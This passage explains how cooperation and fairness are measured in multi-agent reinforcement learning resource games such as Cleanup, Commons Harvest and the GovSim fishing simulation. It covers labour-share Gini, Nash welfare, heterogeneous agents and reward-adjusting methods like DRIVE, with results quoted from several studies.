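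A larger stock is also not always better. A full patch grows nothing, so a count near the maximum means that the agents could have taken more. The count is most useful alongside U. When U is low, few apples indicate depletion, while many apples indicate that the agents are too cautious or cannot find the food. The count also depends on map size, so dividing it by the number of apple sites would make it easier to compare across maps.

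The timing of the count also matters. A count at the final step would not distinguish agents that eat the last apples just before the map resets from agents that stripped the map at the start, but an average over the episode would.

### Who does the work

E compares what agents receive, so it misses differences in what they contribute. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which appeared in July 2026 in the format of a 2022 conference, adds a measure of how evenly agents share the labour. In Cleanup, an agent's labour L_i is the number of steps on which it uses the cleaning action. The new measure, M, applies a version of the Gini formula to these numbers:

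$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |L_i - L_j|}{2(N-1)\sum_k L_k}$$

M is 0 if one agent does all the cleaning and 1 if all do the same amount. The formula has N − 1 where the 2017 equality measure has N, so the lowest possible value is 0 for any group size instead of 1/N. The study changes E in the same way, which makes its E values look lower than those in other papers. With two agents, an E of 0.60 in this study corresponds to 0.80 on the 2017 scale.

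The experiment used two agents and ten runs per method, and the cleaning beam failed half the time. The table shows E converted to the 2017 scale, where the lowest possible value for two agents is 0.5.

| Training method | U | E | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Altruism combined with fairness | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

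Inequity aversion, which penalises gaps in reward, gave a fairly high E, but M shows that the agents mostly did not share the cleaning. In seven of the ten runs, one agent cleaned and the other rarely or never did. Rewards were fairly equal mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner. Both agents cleaned regularly in two runs, so the average M of 0.22 mixes two different outcomes and does not describe a typical run.

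The combined method rewards an agent for the other's expected future return and for a more equal split between them. Strengthening altruism alone increased the total amount of cleaning, while strengthening the preference for fairness alone left the total about the same but spread the work more evenly, so it helps to measure both the amount of work and how it is divided. When agents placed very little weight on their own returns, both E and M fell sharply.

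M has its own limits. It counts attempts to clean, so an agent that fires at clean water is recorded as working. It is undefined if nobody cleans. Equal labour is also not always the most productive, since specialists avoid walking between the river and the orchard.

The evidence on that last point is mixed. In the two-agent study, runs with a single cleaner collected much less, perhaps because one unreliable beam could not keep up with the waste. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, from October 2026, reports the opposite for Cleanup with five agents. The most productive group collected 1,530 apples, and its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. The poorest earned nothing, while the richest ate a third of the apples. In another group, the agents split both the cleaning and the apples about equally, and the total was about 12% lower.

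The agents in that second group did not know one another's rewards. Each learned to predict its own reward, used the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it saw them do, and applied inequity aversion to those estimates. It also estimated what each of the others was likely to earn next. The second estimate matters in Cleanup because an agent that has just cleaned appears to be earning little at that moment, although apples are about to grow for it.

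### Nash welfare and the lowest return

Because large totals can leave some agents with nothing, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* also reports the lowest return and *Nash welfare*, a form of geometric mean. With R̄_i for agent i's return averaged over many episodes, and with any negative return replaced by zero, Nash welfare is

$$W = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} (1 + \bar{R}_i)\right)^{1/N} - 1$$

Adding 1 to each return prevents a single zero from making the whole product zero. For a given total, W is highest when all returns are equal, and it then equals the mean return. Three groups of four agents show how it differs from U and E in a 1,000-step episode:

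| Returns | U | E | Lowest return | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 600, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 24 |
| 900, 100, 100, 100 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 174 |
| 300, 300, 300, 300 | 1.2 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

U and E don't distinguish the first two groups, but W is about seven times higher in the second, where nobody goes without. In the Cleanup experiment, the group that collected 1,530 apples had a W of 70, although its agents averaged about 300. The group that shared the cleaning had a W of 270, equal to its mean return.

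Because W uses each agent's average over episodes, turn-taking counts as fair, even though each episode is as unequal as it can be. The 2017 definition of E left open whether turn-taking counts as fair. If two agents take turns collecting all 100 apples, each averages 50 and W is 50. If the same agent collects them all every time, W is about 9.

Replacing negative returns with zero keeps W defined, but an agent that loses 200 then counts the same as one that breaks even. W would therefore not have shown how badly the permanent cleaners fared in Gallego's experiments. In one of its games, where some agents must take a small penalty to open a door for the others, the study avoids this problem by adding 5 to every return first. Using the lowest return as the measure doesn't require such an adjustment.

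The choice of measure can change which method appears best. The study tested 108 configurations in five-agent Cleanup and 132 each with three and seven agents. It picked the best configuration by total return and then by W, each time subtracting the standard deviation across runs to favour reliable settings. At every group size, the best configuration by total return used a method whose agents could see one another's true rewards, while the best by W used one whose agents relied on their own estimates.

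Agents can reach a high W without caring about one another. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, the highest W came from a control that added a running total of an agent's own recent rewards to its current reward and used no information about the others. This changes the size and timing of the learning signal but leaves the agent entirely self-interested. Any method that adds a social term to the reward also changes the signal's size and timing, so part of its success may come from those changes rather than from the social content.

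The same game produced another mismatch between output and welfare. One method based on the agents' own estimates doubled the total return of plain PPO, and its agents ate apples four times later on average. Agents with access to true rewards managed the stock better and collected even more apples. However, almost all of the extra apples went to one agent, most of the others gained nothing, and W was lower than under plain PPO.

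### Agents that differ from one another

All these measures treat the agents as interchangeable. Suppose five agents earn 0.5 per apple and five earn 1.5, as in the experiment by Demir and colleagues, and each picks 100 apples. They behave identically, but their returns are 50 and 150, which gives an E of 0.75. To reach an E of 1, the high earners would have to pick a third as many apples as the low earners. Someone who cares about equal income might want that, but someone who cares about equal effort or equal access would not.

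Demir and colleagues report S and P separately for each type, which avoids settling the question in advance. Besides the experiment with unequal rewards, they ran one in which five agents had a normal tagging beam and five had a wider one. Without a social term in their reward, the agents fought a great deal, and those with wide beams hit more rivals. Adding inequity aversion raised returns, S and P overall but widened the gaps between the two types on these measures, which averages over all ten agents would not have shown.

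Demir and colleagues amended the training reward as well as the reporting. Inequity aversion compares running totals of recent rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. They rescale each agent's running total e_i by the lowest and highest values it has reached so far:

$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

A low earner near the top of its own range then no longer appears worse off than a high earner near the top of its range. The researchers can also strengthen the social term for agents with more power over the game, such as those with wide beams. Agents exchange estimates with those in view instead of seeing everyone's rewards at all times. With all three changes, the low earners no longer singled out the high earners for attack, and the types with different beams behaved more alike. The paper shows these results in learning curves and gives no table of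 values.

The rescaling relies on what an agent has experienced, which may be far below what it could have achieved. If rivals keep an agent away from the apples and its running total has never exceeded 0.5, it scores 0.8 when its total is 0.4. A rival that has reached 5 and is now at 2 scores 0.4, so the method would treat the excluded agent as better off. Using the best result that an agent of each type could reach would avoid the problem, but researchers would have to work that out beforehand.

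*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes a similar test in Cleanup, where two of five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Under every method, these two ate about as many apples as the others but ended with about twice the return, so the outcome would count as unequal under E.

### When rewards change during training

U and W depend on the size of the rewards, which is a problem if that size changes. Altmann and colleagues study this case because sensors wear out and people revise their feedback. In their method, DRIVE, agents adjust one another's rewards. An agent whose last step went at least as well as it expected sends its reward to the agents in view. Each replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reward it was sent. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the agent that replied subtracts the same kind of difference from its own.

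In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. When this last case repeats, the defector sends 0, and the exploited player replies with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector ends up with −3 and the exploited player with 0, so exploiting a cooperator no longer benefits the defector. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the replies by ten, so the method doesn't need retuning. It does require agents to report their rewards truthfully.

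Altmann and colleagues compared methods in a commons game with twelve agents, running each 20 times. Because they altered the rewards during training, they used S instead of total reward to judge cooperation. Their version of S suits this purpose because it is based on the steps on which agents collect apples. The 2017 formula, which uses steps with positive reward, could have failed here. Agents lose 0.01 on every step, and one of the altered reward schedules scales down all rewards and then adds 0.001. If the rewards are scaled down enough, even a step without an apple brings a positive reward, and the formula would count every step as a harvest.

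With unaltered rewards, MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed size, had the highest S, followed closely by DRIVE. When the rewards changed, MATE kept its advantage in this game under only one of the four schedules, a gradual increase. DRIVE maintained its performance under three schedules and recovered from temporary drops under the fourth.

The main comparison covers only S for this game, so it does not show how much the agents collected or how evenly. The paper puts total reward, E and P in an appendix. A method can raise S by making agents slower to find apples, so MATE's small lead over DRIVE does not by itself show that MATE manages the stock better.

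### Language agents that negotiate over a stock

The agents in these studies can move, harvest and fire, and a few exchange numbers. GovSim, the 2024 simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse*, lets agents talk. In its fishing scenario, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private and then discuss the results as a group. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left.

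The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, from a full lake indefinitely. Because this limit is known, GovSim can improve on two of the older measures. It defines efficiency as a fraction of the best sustainable harvest, whereas U has no fixed maximum. It can also measure over-use directly, as the share of catches that exceed what the stock can replace, instead of inferring it from timing, as S requires. GovSim keeps a Gini-based measure of equality.

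The best model of 2024 kept the resource alive for the full twelve months in fewer than 54% of runs, and removing the discussion led to more overuse. Those models are now several generations old, so their survival rates are weak evidence about current systems. The measures are less dated, though survival is a low standard. A lake that ends every month with 6 tons of fish counts as surviving, but it yields at most 6 tons a month, while a healthy lake could yield 50.
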